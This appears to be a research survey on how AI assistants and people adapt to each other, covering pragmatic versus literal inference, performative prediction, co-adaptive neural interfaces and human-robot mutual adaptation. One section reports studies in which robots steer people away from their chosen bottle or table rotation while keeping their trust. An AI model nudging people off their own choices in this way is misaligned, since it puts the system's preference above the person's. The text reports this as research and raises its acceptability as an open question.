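Let $U(P, A)$ be the payoff that both parties receive, with subscripts for the four levels above. The proof has three steps:

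1. The pragmatic assistant $A_3$ is the best response to the pedagogic person $P_2$, so $U(P_2, A_3) \ge U(P_2, A_1)$.
2. The pedagogic person does at least as well with the literal assistant $A_1$ as the literal person $P_0$ does, since she takes it into account, so $U(P_2, A_1) \ge U(P_0, A_1)$.
3. The literal assistant is the best response to the literal person, so $U(P_0, A_1) \ge U(P_0, A_3)$.

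Together these give

$$U(P_2, A_3) \ge U(P_2, A_1) \ge U(P_0, A_1) \ge U(P_0, A_3).$$

The proof covers every game in which both parties receive the same payoff. It still holds if the person makes mistakes, because step 2 requires only that trying to teach the literal assistant doesn't leave her worse off.

The block example shows how large the differences can be. Suppose the person is otherwise rational and wants the low shape 20% of the time, as the assistant expects. The table gives the share of rounds in which she gets the shape she wants.

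| | Literal assistant | Pragmatic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic person | 80% | 100% |
| Literal person | 80% | 60% |

The figure is 60% because a literal person who wants the tall shape starts at the side half the time, and the pragmatic assistant takes this as a request for the low shape.

The literal assistant is the better choice for a designer who wants to avoid the worst outcome, but the ranking does not show that it does better on average. In this example, the pragmatic assistant does 20 percentage points better than the literal assistant with a pedagogic person and 20 points worse with a literal person, so it does better on average if more than half of people are pedagogic. If people wanted the low shape only 5% of the time, about 90% of them would have to be pedagogic for the pragmatic assistant to do better.

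### The test on real demonstrations

Milli and Dragan then used the paths from Ho and colleagues' second experiment, which had recruited 60 people. A literal and a pragmatic assistant each tried to infer from a path which of the eight reward functions the person had been given. As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic assistant was significantly less accurate with people who were just doing the task than the literal assistant was with people who were trying to teach.

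The theorem also predicts that the pragmatic assistant will do at least as well as the literal one with people who are trying to teach. The pragmatic assistant was slightly less accurate with them, though the difference was not significant. Based on these data, a designer would have no reason to choose the pragmatic assistant for either group.

The pragmatic assistant did better when simulated people followed the pedagogic model exactly, so the problem was how real people differed from the model. Milli and Dragan suggest that people vary. The literal model better described 89.7% of the people who were just doing the task, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0% of those trying to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70% of teachers were pedagogic and the rest literal, the pragmatic assistant's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal assistant's barely changed.

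Milli and Dragan acknowledge that this explains only part of the result. At 90%, the pragmatic assistant would still have beaten the literal one, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways. A pragmatic assistant that assumed a mixture of literal and pedagogic behaviour predicted people's actions much better, but its inferences about the reward function did not improve.

This can happen because a model that predicts actions better may still be worse for inferring goals. Milli and Dragan prove this with a small numerical example, which can be retold with nine invented programmers who each name a function.

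| | Adds "simple" | Uses the bare name | Adds "horner" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any version will do | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Wants Horner's method | 0 | 2 | 4 |

In an accurate model, a third of each group uses the bare name. If the assistant also assumes that the two goals are equally common, the bare name leaves its belief in Horner's method at 50%. In a less accurate model, two-thirds of those who want Horner's method use the bare name. With that model, the assistant's belief rises to 67%, which is correct, since two of the three people who used the bare name wanted Horner's method.

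The less accurate model does better only because its error cancels out another error. The assistant wrongly assumes that the goals are equally common, when twice as many people want Horner's method. If the assistant started with the right proportions, the accurate model would also give 67%. Improving an assistant's model of the person may therefore help little, or even do harm, if the assistant's other assumptions are wrong.

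### What she could reach once she learns

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic assistant responds more to what a person does, even when its model of her is wrong, and so gives her more control over the outcome. Their reply is compatible with Milli and Dragan's ranking because it concerns which goals she could reach once she learned how the assistant interprets her, while the ranking concerns the expected payoff when her policy is fixed.

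Goal-attainment power makes the difference visible. The table counts the two shapes as the only goals, with $b = 0.2$ and $\zeta = 2$.

| Assistant | Person | $C$ for low | $C$ for tall | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | Literal or pedagogic | 0 | 1 | 0 bits |
| Pragmatic | Literal | 1 | ½ | 0.32 bits |
| Pragmatic | Pedagogic | 1 | 1 | 1 bit |

Learning does not help the person with the literal assistant, because neither of her moves leads to the low shape. With the pragmatic assistant, if she gets the low shape by mistake, she can avoid it next time by starting on top. Even before she learns this, her power is higher with the pragmatic assistant, because the measure of power gives both shapes equal weight. Her expected payoff is higher with the literal assistant at first, because it weights each shape by how often she wants it.

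Whether the pragmatic assistant is better for her overall depends on how quickly she learns. Before she does, it gives her the right shape in 60% of rounds, compared with 80% for the literal assistant. Afterwards, it gives her the right shape every time. If she learns after five rounds, the two assistants do equally well over the first ten. If she wanted the low shape only 1% of the time and the assistant knew this, it would take almost 50 later rounds to make up for each round before she learned. If she could not undo a mistake, the later gains might never make up for it.

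The ranking also depends on the assistant's starting belief. Step 3 relies on the literal assistant being the best response to the literal person, which requires it to know how often she wants each shape. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.2 that she wants the low shape, because most people want the tall one, but she wants the low shape half the time. The literal assistant then gives her the right shape in 50% of rounds, and the pragmatic assistant in 75%, even if she never learns to signal. The reply is therefore most convincing for people with unusual goals.

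### When people can see the assistant's guess

People can only learn how an assistant interprets them if they see what it concludes. Milli and Dragan's data come from Ho and colleagues' second experiment, in which participants received no feedback during their demonstrations, so the data can't be used to test this part of the reply. Better evidence comes from programming by example, in which a person gives examples of what a program should do and the assistant guesses the program. The person sees each guess and can add another example if it is wrong.

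*Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings* (Pu, Vaduguru and colleagues, 2024) describes someone who wants a regular expression, a pattern that matches certain text, and gives the example "123-7890". The pattern "three digits, a hyphen and four digits" fits, but so does a pattern that accepts any text. A literal assistant considers both equally good, while a pragmatic one prefers the first because someone who wanted to accept any text would probably have chosen a different example.

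In *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* (2020), Pu, Ellis and colleagues asked 48 people to convey patterns on a grid by placing a few symbols. People needed 2.8 fewer symbols on average with a pragmatic assistant than with a literal one, and 77% found the pragmatic one easier to communicate with. Some learned that the pragmatic assistant could infer a pattern's size from opposite corners.

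People also became more efficient with practice. They saved about 0.14 symbols per trial with the pragmatic assistant and 0.04 with the literal one, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Milli and Dragan had suggested that simpler assistants might be better if people found them easier to teach, but in this task people found the more complex assistant easier to teach.

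Vaithilingam, Pu and Glassman (2023), in *The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis*, had 30 people convey regular expressions to both kinds of assistant. Half of them could give only positive examples, which the pattern should accept. This resembles the block problem, because positive examples of a narrow pattern also fit a broader one and so cannot rule it out. People succeeded in 95% of tasks with the pragmatic assistant and 48% with the literal one.

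The other half could also give examples that the pattern should reject. Their success rates were 98% with the pragmatic assistant and 97% with the literal one. This richer way to communicate nearly eliminated the difference, just as the person with the blocks would have no trouble if she could ask for the low shape. Across both groups, people still needed fewer examples with the pragmatic assistant, a median of two per task compared with five with the literal one.

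In 2024, Pu and colleagues replayed examples from these two studies to both kinds of assistant. The table gives the share of patterns that each assistant identified.

| Task | Assistant people had originally addressed | Literal assistant | Pragmatic assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid patterns | Literal | 63.8% | 74.8% |
| Grid patterns | Pragmatic | 15.5% | 91.8% |
| Regular expressions | Literal | 28.3% | 88.3% |
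| Regular expressions | Pragmatic | 13.3% | 81.7% |

The pragmatic assistant did better even with examples that people had given to a literal one. This only appears to contradict Milli and Dragan's results, because none of these people were literal in their sense. Everyone was trying to teach, since an example's only purpose is to be understood. The replays also put the literal assistant at a disadvantage when people had originally addressed a pragmatic one. Those people had stopped adding examples once the pragmatic assistant understood them, whereas a live user of the literal assistant would have kept adding them.

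Pu and colleagues also ran a live test with eight people and a larger set of regular expressions. To respond quickly enough, their assistant used a fixed ranking of patterns that approximated pragmatic reasoning. People succeeded in 94% of tasks with it and 66% with a literal assistant. The small word-guessing study by Çelikok and colleagues, in which people also saw the AI's next question before answering again, had results in the same direction.

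These studies support using a pragmatic assistant when people act mainly to be understood and can correct its guesses. They give little support for using one that watches a person do her own work and acts before she can object, a situation closer to the one in Milli and Dragan's data. A programmer who names a function may be sending the assistant a message, following her team's style, or both.

An update that replaced the pragmatic block-builder with a literal one would also make what she had learned useless. If she wanted the low shape and put her block at the side as usual, she would get the tall one. Placing the block on top next time would not help either.

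## Why help designed for an unchanging person can drift or cycle

If an assistant keeps learning from a person's past behaviour as though she were not adapting to the assistant, three things can go wrong:

- Cycling: both parties keep changing their policies and keep returning to where they started.
- Drift: their policies keep moving in one direction although her goal has stayed the same.
- A stable but bad outcome: neither party has a reason to change, given what the other does, but she would be better off if they behaved differently.

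### Two parties in a corridor

A person and a delivery robot meet in a corridor. Each can walk by the window or by the wall, and they can pass if they choose different sides. Suppose both start by the window, and each makes the best response to the other's last move. Both step to the wall at the same moment and block each other again. Then both step back to the window, and the cycle repeats forever.

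The cycle ends if both parties sometimes stay put instead of changing sides. If each blocked party independently changes sides with probability $p$, they pass when exactly one of them moves, which happens with probability $2p(1-p)$ at each step. On average, they need 5.6 steps at $p = 0.9$ and two at $p = 0.5$. They never pass if both always move or both always stay.

The robot and the person also pass each other if the robot waits while she steps aside. In level-k terms, a level-0 party stays on its side, a level-1 party expects this and steps aside, and a level-2 party expects the other to step aside and so stays put. A level-1 party and a level-2 party pass each other immediately. Two level-1 parties cycle, repeatedly stepping into each other's way, and two level-2 parties stand facing each other. So deeper reasoning helps the robot only if she doesn't reason equally deeply.

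### Help that creates its own need

Drift needs only two lines of algebra. Let $m$ be the amount of help and $h$ the person's effort, from 0 to 1. She eases off in proportion to the help she gets, and the assistant treats any shortfall in her effort as need:

$$h_t = 1 - a\,m_t, \qquad m_{t+1} = b\,(1 - h_t) = ab\,m_t.$$

Each round multiplies the help by $ab$. The table starts from $m = 0.1$ with $b = 1.5$.

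| Round | Help if $a = 0.5$ | Effort if $a = 0.5$ | Help if $a = 0.8$ | Effort if $a = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 14 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.28 | 0 |

With $a = 0.5$, help shrinks by a quarter each round, toward zero. With $a = 0.8$, it grows by a fifth each round, and after about 14 rounds she makes no effort at all, although she could have done everything herself. Help then stays at 1.5, a stable but bad outcome. Starting with a hundredth as much help would only delay the end of her effort to round 40.

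These numbers are only illustrative. Some people put in less effort when they have an AI assistant, but the experiments that measured this kept the assistant's behaviour the same, so they cannot show whether changes in the person's behaviour and the assistant's would reinforce each other.

A second-order assistant would consider that she might be easing off because she expects help. It would notice that the shortfall grows whenever it helps more, and estimate how much she would do on her own. Here that amount is $h + a\,m = 1$, so she needs no help.

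A real need makes the mistake harder to see. Suppose she can't do a tenth of the work herself, so that her effort is $h = 0.9 - a\,m$. With $a = 0.5$, help and her effort both settle at 0.6. If the assistant responded only to the real need, it would give 0.15 of help, and her effort would be about 0.83. But the records of the assistant that gives 0.6 would look perfect, because it observes a shortfall of 0.4 and gives 1.5 times that much help, as its designers intended. The outcome is bad only if her own effort matters, which the assistant's rule doesn't take into account.

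### Retraining on data the assistant has changed

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of such loops. A prediction is performative if it changes the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let $\theta$ be the settings of a predictive model, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ the distribution of data that results from using it, and $\ell(z; \theta)$ its loss, or error, on a piece of data $z$. Repeated retraining chooses the model that would have done best on the data from the previous one:

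$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(z; \theta)\big].$$

A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

In this condition, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ describe the loss, not a person's reliability or a discount factor:

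- $\varepsilon$ is how strongly people respond. It limits how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the model.
- $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change. If it is large, a small shift in the data can greatly change which model is best.
- $\gamma$ is the least curvature of the loss. If it is large, the loss has a sharp minimum, and a shift in the data moves the best model less.

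Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. The effort model fits this exactly if the assistant chooses $m$ to minimise $\tfrac{1}{2}(m - bx)^2$, where $x$ is the shortfall it observed. Then $\varepsilon = a$, $\beta = b = 1.5$ and $\gamma = 1$, so the ratio is $ab$. The model converges only if $a$ is below two-thirds, which is why help fades at $a = 0.5$ and grows at $a = 0.8$.

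Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail if any one of their assumptions does not hold. If the loss has no curvature, the retrained model can jump between two extremes forever, even when people barely respond to it. Another of their examples, in which no stable model exists, can be adapted to the corridor. The robot displays a forecast of the probability that the person will walk by the window. She walks by the wall if the forecast is at least one-half, and by the window otherwise. A robot that retrains on her last choice forecasts 1, then 0, then 1, and is wrong every time. Its squared error is always 1, while a constant forecast of one-half would have a squared error of ¼.

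Retraining on all past data, instead of only the latest, works much better here because the old data limit how far each new result can move the forecast. After two wrong forecasts, the robot would forecast ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½, ³⁄₇ and so on, approaching one-half. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, proved a general result of this kind for learners with "no regret", which in the long run do as well on average as the best fixed model would have done on the same data. If such a learner picks at random among all the models it has used, the mixture is approximately stable, however people respond.

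A single stable model is harder to guarantee. Farina and Perdomo note that one may not exist, and that when $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ exceeds 1, finding one can be as hard as finding an equilibrium of a general game. According to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), a stable mixture can be converted into a single stable model when the 2020 conditions hold.

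A stable model can also perform badly. It is the best model for the data it produces, but another model might have lower loss on the data that it produces in turn. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the stable model and the best model are close when people respond weakly and the loss is sufficiently curved. With stronger responses, they can be far apart. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which $\varepsilon$ is between $\gamma/(2\beta)$ and $\gamma/\beta$, so retraining is sure to converge, but it converges to the model with the highest loss.

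### When the assistant acts as well as predicts

An assistant's actions also affect which situations come up next. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) extended the theory to policies that change both the rewards and the probabilities of later states. They describe cooperation between people and AI as closely related.

One of their examples has a single state and two actions, which can stand for explaining a step to the person and doing it for her. If the assistant explains a share $\theta$ of the steps, explaining earns $\tfrac{1}{2} - \varepsilon\theta$ and doing earns $\tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon\theta$. This could happen if each further explanation adds less but helps her make better use of everything else the assistant does. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, explaining a quarter of the steps earns 0.525 on average. Retraining would make the assistant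 stop explaining, because doing earns 0.55 and explaining only 0.45. Both actions would then earn 0.5, so its data would give it no reason to start again.

Mandal and colleagues proved that retraining converges if people respond smoothly and the assistant is penalized heavily enough for concentrating on a few situations and actions. With ten states, a discount factor of 0.9, and sensitivities of 0.1 for rewards and 0.01 for transitions, the proof requires a penalty weight above about 2.7 million. If rewards are at most 1, the assistant would then almost ignore them. Retraining may well converge with a much smaller penalty, but the proof does not cover that.

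Later work relaxed these assumptions. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) allows the environment to depend on its own past as well as on the current policy, as it would if people took time to adjust. One of its methods uses the same policy several times before retraining, which gives people time to respond. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for the best policy directly, since a stable one may be worse.

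Random mixtures help less with policies than with predictions. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes two kinds of stability. A mixture is locally stable if no small change to it looks worthwhile in the situations the assistant now meets. It is globally stable if no other policy would do better, including policies that lead to different situations. An assistant can always reach local stability, however people respond, but in one of Mandal's examples no mixture comes close to global stability. A change that matters only late in a task has little effect on the local test if the assistant seldom gets that far, but it may be essential to a policy that would get that far.

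Mandal also assumes that the environment responds to whichever policy the assistant drew from the mixture. A person who knew her assistant chose its policy at random each morning might respond to the randomness itself, for example by relying on the assistant less.

### Partners that no assistant can be sure of learning

Performative prediction usually assumes that the same model always produces the same response, but a person who remembers may respond differently the second time. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, studied what an assistant can learn about such a person when the two repeat the same game indefinitely. The assistant knows the payoffs but not the person's strategy. It aims to earn as much per round, in the long run, as if it had used the best single action from the start.

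An assistant may be unable to recover from a wrong first guess if the person is unforgiving. Suppose there are two ways to organise a project's files. She has one in mind, and if the assistant ever uses the other, she works around it from then on. Each round scores 2 if they cooperate and 1 if she works around the assistant. The assistant has to guess on the first round, so it can't guarantee an average score above 1.5 whichever way she prefers.

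Loftin and Oliehoek's main theorem covers people who do forgive. They call a partner open-ended if the assistant's long-run payoff from sticking to an action is the same whatever happened before. In their game, both parties score 1 when they choose the same one of $N$ actions and 0 otherwise. For $N$ of at least 3, they prove that every learning algorithm has some open-ended partner with whom it falls short of the best single action by about

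$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{N-2}{N}\right)^2$$

or more. With ten actions, the shortfall is at least about 0.32 points per round.

The proof covers two kinds of assistant and then combines the two cases. If the assistant eventually settles on one action, the partner acts at random until the assistant has probably settled, then cooperates only on an action the assistant was unlikely to choose. If the assistant never stops experimenting, the partner predicts how long each experiment will last and starts to cooperate only after that, so the assistant gives up on each action just before it would have worked.

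An assistant can avoid this result if its partner is what Loftin and Oliehoek call flexible. With a flexible partner, the assistant can judge within a fixed time what an action will earn, whatever happened before. An existing algorithm then does as well in the long run as the best single action. A person who responds only to the assistant's last 20 actions, for example, is flexible.

A person with a long memory may be slow to respond when the assistant changes its behaviour. Suppose she gives equal weight to everything the assistant has ever done, a rule called fictitious play, and it has behaved in one way for 1,000 rounds. She would need more than 1,000 rounds of new behaviour before she changed her own. A trial of 500 rounds would wrongly suggest that the new behaviour doesn't work.

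The theorem rules out a guarantee of success with every forgiving partner, but real people may be much easier to learn about than the partners in the proof, who know the assistant's algorithm. For some algorithms, no computer program could behave as those partners do. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming that people adapt for a reason, such as a belief about the assistant at a limited level of a cognitive hierarchy. They leave open whether this assumption would give a guarantee. The level-by-level training in *NestRL* builds on their suggestion.

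Çelikok and colleagues, in their work on social cooperation, get a guarantee by restricting the population. They assume that each person does about as well as her best fixed action would have done against what her partner did, and that any two members of the population can cooperate well with each other. Both assumptions are necessary, because people who met only the first might settle into a poor routine, and people who met only the second might punish a newcomer's first mistake forever. The assistant imitates a member of the population until it has learned its partner's preferences, then commits to a fixed way of acting and lets the partner adapt.

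The guarantee needs a lot of data. With three actions, two types of person and five rounds of imitation, the bound on the assistant's imitation error is uninformative until the assistant has hundreds of millions of recorded interactions. Far fewer might be enough in practice.

### Interfaces that learn along with their users

Some of the best evidence about people and machines adapting to each other comes from interfaces that read signals from muscles or the brain. A program called a decoder turns the signals into movements of a cursor or a robotic limb. The user learns to control the decoder while it learns to interpret the user's signals.

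In *Predicting and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, Madduri, Yamagami and colleagues had 14 people control a cursor with their muscles while the decoder adapted. They modelled the user and the decoder as players in a game, each trading off accuracy against effort. The decoder's learning rate affected both how well people controlled the cursor and how they used their muscles. According to Orange's *Co adaptation when the algorithm learns too fast for humans*, a decoder that recalibrated too quickly worsened performance and hindered the user's learning. This fits the corridor model, where responding less readily helps, although worse performance doesn't prove cycling.

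The review *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces* reports that completely retraining a brain interface's decoder every day disrupts the user's learning. With occasional adjustments, users show signs of skill similar to those they develop with a fixed decoder. The review also cites models in which the combined system becomes unstable if the user's and the decoder's learning rates are badly matched.

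It is hard to tell from such data how the user has changed. In *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, Waggoner (2026) points out that Madduri and colleagues estimated each user's policy by fitting a straight-line relationship between the task and muscle activity. When the decoder changes, the cursor ends up in different places, which can change the fitted line even if the user's policy stays the same.

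For example, suppose a user's muscle activity is always the square of the cursor's distance from the target. If distances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best-fitting line through zero has a slope of 0.75. If a new decoder spreads them evenly between 0 and 2, the slope is 1.5. The user seems twice as responsive, even though their policy hasn't changed. Waggoner also proves the reverse, that a user's policy can change while the estimates stay the same.

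One of Waggoner's remedies is to add small random changes to the decoder and measure how the user responds. The assistant in the effort model could likewise vary its help at random to measure how much of the person's shortfall was a response to help and how much was real need, but she would sometimes get too much help or too little.

Interfaces are also an easier case than most assistance because researchers set the target, so they know where the user is trying to move the cursor. Many decoders learn by comparing the cursor's movement with that target. *Guiding functional reorganization of motor redundancy using a body-machine interface* notes that such methods may not work when the user's goal is less clear. An assistant that has to infer a person's goal could mistake a change in her strategy for a change in what she wants.

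### When ignoring adaptation does no harm

If the person would act the same way whatever the assistant did, a designer can safely treat her as unchanging. In Perdomo and colleagues' terms, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is then the same for every model, and ordinary training finds a model that is both stable and the best available. In the effort model, this means $a = 0$. If her real need were 0.1, the assistant would give 0.15 units of help and stay there.

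A weak response does little harm either. With $a = 0.05$, help would settle at 0.162, about 8% more than the real need warrants. A tool that corrects a program's indentation probably gets a weak response, since few people would change how they design software because of it.

A designer may also decide that only the person should adapt. Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015), in *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, proved that, under their assumptions, an adapting decoder cannot outperform the best fixed decoder once the user has learned to use the fixed one as well as possible. In their experiments, people did learn to match fixed decoders. A fixed decoder doesn't change in response to its user, so this kind of cycle cannot start. Its designers still have to consider how the user will adapt, because the best fixed decoder is the one that works best after the user has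 learned it, which may not be the one that works best on the first day.

Choosing that decoder in advance requires knowing a lot about the user. *Co-adaptive learning over a countable space* (2016) proves that, under different and fairly mild assumptions, a user and decoder that learn together can outperform a user learning with a fixed decoder. In simulations of an interface controlled by body movements, *A Framework for Optimizing Co-adaptation in Body-Machine Interfaces* likewise found better results when both sides adapted than when only the user did. A fixed assistant is therefore most attractive when its designers can predict how people will learn to use it, because the user alone has to make up for a bad prediction.

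## Planning and training for a person who adapts

When designers cannot foresee how people will learn to use a fixed assistant, they can have the assistant predict how each person will adapt while working with them. The first methods had a robot plan with a very simple model of how people adapt. More recent methods train an assistant with simulated partners that adapt to it.

### A single number for willingness to change

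Suppose a person and a robot have to carry a table out of a room. They can turn it so that the robot faces the door, which lets its sensors see the exit, or so that the robot faces back into the room. If they push in opposite directions, the table doesn't move. If the person starts turning it so that the robot faces the room, a robot that always gives way will have a harder time at the door, but one that never gives way may get stuck with a person who won't either.

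*Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation via a Bounded Memory Based Model* (Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that takes into account how willing a person is to change. Its bounded-memory adaptation model assumes that she follows one way of doing the task at a time and infers the robot's way from its last $k$ steps. If the two differ, she switches to the robot's way with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise keeps her own. She never switches if $\alpha = 0$, and she switches after one disagreement if $\alpha = 1$. This is far simpler than the nested beliefs of an interactive POMDP, because a single number describes how she adapts.

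The robot cannot observe $\alpha$ directly, so it infers $\alpha$ from what she does when they disagree. Suppose it starts by treating five values of $\alpha$ as equally likely, and she keeps pushing her own way.

| $\alpha$ | Probability at the start | Chance that she would insist | Probability after she insists once | After she insists twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 100% | 40% | 53% |
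| 0.25 | 20% | 75% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 50% | 20% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 25% | 10% | 3% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The chance that she will switch at the next disagreement is the average of $\alpha$, weighted by these probabilities. It falls from 50% to 25% after one refusal and to 17% after two.

Whether the robot should keep pushing depends on what it could gain. In the simulations of Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017), in *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, the better rotation was worth 20 points and the worse one 15, and each step of delay reduced the value by a tenth. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that the robot can either give way now for 15 points or push once more and then give way if she still refuses. If she switches with probability $p$, pushing once more is worth

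$$0.9\,\big(20p + 15(1-p)\big) = 13.5 + 4.5p,$$

which is more than 15 when $p$ is above one-third. The robot should therefore push at the start, when $p$ is 50%, and give way after one refusal.

Equal starting probabilities are convenient but not necessary. Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues estimated each participant's $\alpha$ by dividing the number of times the participant switched by the number of disagreements, then used the distribution of these estimates as the robot's starting belief.

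### Tables and bottles

The 2016 study had 69 participants, according to *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar, Chen and Wang, 2024). Participants found the robot more trustworthy than one that pursued the best strategy without considering whether they would adapt, although the p-value of 0.048 was just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues then tested whether speaking would help. They recruited 151 people online, who chose rotations by clicking buttons and watched videos of the result. Of the three robots, one could only push, while the other two could also speak when their plan included it.

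| What the robot could say | Participants who changed to its rotation | Trust compared with the silent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | – |
| "Let's rotate the table clockwise" | 100% | Equivalent |
| "I think I know the best way of doing the task" | 79% | Not shown to be equivalent |

The difference between 79% and 60% was not statistically significant. Removing "I think" from the sentence raised the share to 90% in a follow-up with 52 people, but this difference was not significant either. Several participants doubted that the robot knew best, a claim they could not check and that the command did not make. People may also have followed the command readily because they had little reason to prefer their own rotation, which the set-up merely made look closer.

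In the table task, a robot has a practical reason to give way, since the table won't move until the robot and the person agree. That reason is absent when a person steers a robotic arm with a joystick, because the arm does all the moving. A robot that maximised only the value of the outcome would ignore the joystick. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) therefore added a penalty for each step on which the person would think the robot was pursuing a different goal from hers.

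The robot needs second-order theory of mind to calculate the penalty. It estimates which goal she would infer from its latest movements. Her chance of switching to a goal is $\alpha$ times the probability she assigns to the robot pursuing that goal. If $\alpha$ is 0.75 and a move to the right makes her 80% sure that the robot is heading for the right-hand bottle, she switches to that bottle with probability 60%. If the robot moves straight ahead and she thinks both bottles are equally likely, her chance of switching to the right-hand bottle is about 38%.

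The researchers asked 51 people to clear two bottles from a table. Each person chose which bottle to take first, and the researchers then made that choice worth 10 points to the robot and the other choice worth 11. Each step of complete disagreement carried a penalty of 0.32, so about three such steps would cancel the one-point advantage.

Of the 16 people whose robot estimated $\alpha$, 12 guided it to the other bottle in at least one of three trials, and nine (56%) did so in the last trial. Only two of 17 changed bottles when the robot followed their preference. People trusted the robot that estimated $\alpha$ more than one that always went for the other bottle. Their trust did not differ significantly from that of people whose robot followed their preference, though the study could have missed a moderate difference with groups this small.

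The robot often began by moving straight ahead, between the bottles. In *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017) describe this as an information-seeking action, because it lets the robot see whether the user follows or keeps pushing the joystick to one side. The delay can also work against the user. Some simulated users who would never give way moved forward at first, and by the time the robot inferred that they were stubborn, it was so close to the other bottle that it kept going toward it.

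These studies show that a robot can change many people's plans without losing their trust. They do not show that the change was good for those people, because the researchers decided which bottle was better. Whether it is acceptable to steer people this way is a separate question. The model also leaves out people who have no plan yet and are waiting to see what the robot does.

### Training one level at a time

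*NestRL*, by Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, does not use a formula for how people adapt. It uses a version of Overcooked in which two cooks stand on opposite sides of a counter and cannot talk. They can make any of three salads, but each salad needs one ingredient from each side, so neither cook can make one alone. They play five episodes in a row, with 40 steps in each to deliver a salad. Each salad is a possible convention, and the pair fails if the cooks pursue different ones.

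Training has three stages:

1. The researchers write three level-0 cooks by hand. Each makes its own salad whatever its partner does.
2. They train level-1 cooks by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from reward by trial and error. A level-1 cook works with all three level-0 cooks but isn't told which one it has, so it must learn to watch and adapt. The level-0 cooks do not change.
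3. They freeze ten level-1 cooks, which stand in for people who adapt, and train the level-2 assistant with them.

The assistant's neural network compresses the history of its play with its partner into a list of numbers, then uses that list and the current scene to choose the next action. The list takes the place of the belief update in an interactive POMDP, so the assistant never calculates a belief about its partner.

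### Why each level stays frozen

Training the assistant and its partner together lets both adapt, but they can develop private signals, which are habits that have nothing to do with cooking and mean something only to that pair. For example, a step to the left might come to mean "potato". Cooks trained in pairs succeeded 100% of the time with their own partner and 18.75% of the time with a partner from another pair. Cooks from different pairs often failed together even when they had settled on the same salad, so the choice of salad cannot have been the only problem.

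*NestRL* includes a theorem that training one level at a time prevents private signals. It defines them strictly, as arbitrary habits that are incompatible with every other way of solving the task, and makes three assumptions:

- The hand-written level-0 policies contain no private signals.
- At each later level, the learner earns the highest possible average reward with at least two lower-level partners, chosen at random with equal probability. Some single policy must also exist that is a best response to all of them.
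- The lower-level partners stay frozen while the learner trains.

The proof compares averages. Let $V_j(\pi)$ be the reward that policy $\pi$ earns with partner $j$, and $V_j^*$ the most that any policy could earn with that partner. With $n$ partners,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} V_j(\pi) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} V_j^*,$$

and the two sides are equal only if $\pi$ does as well as possible with every partner. By assumption some policy achieves this, so a learner with the highest average must achieve it too. A policy that relied on a private signal would work only with a partner who shared the signal, and no level-0 partner does. Level-1 policies therefore contain no private signals, and the same argument then applies to level 2 and beyond.

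Assuming a single best policy means assuming that a cook who has to watch its partner before choosing a salad can do as well as one who knew the partner's plan from the start. This is plausible if only delivery before the deadline counts, but not if speed matters. In practice, learners also fall short of the highest possible reward. The strict definition also does not cover a habit that works with all the training partners but confuses a newcomer. With unfamiliar partners, the success rate of cooks trained one level at a time fell by between 4.9 and 27.7 percentage points, depending on the type of network, compared with 81 points for those trained together.

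### Results in the kitchen

The researchers compared their network with five alternatives, all designed to adapt to a partner. After training with level-0 cooks, the alternatives succeeded about 95% of the time with them but only 35% to 56% of the time with unfamiliar level-1 cooks. The table shows success rates with unfamiliar level-1 cooks after each kind of training.

| Network | Trained with fixed partners | Trained with adaptive partners |
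|---|---|---|
| NestRL's own | 63% | 82% |
| PACE | 56% | 83% |
| Generalist | 53% | 87% |
| LIAM | 50% | 70% |
| LILI | 44% | 68% |
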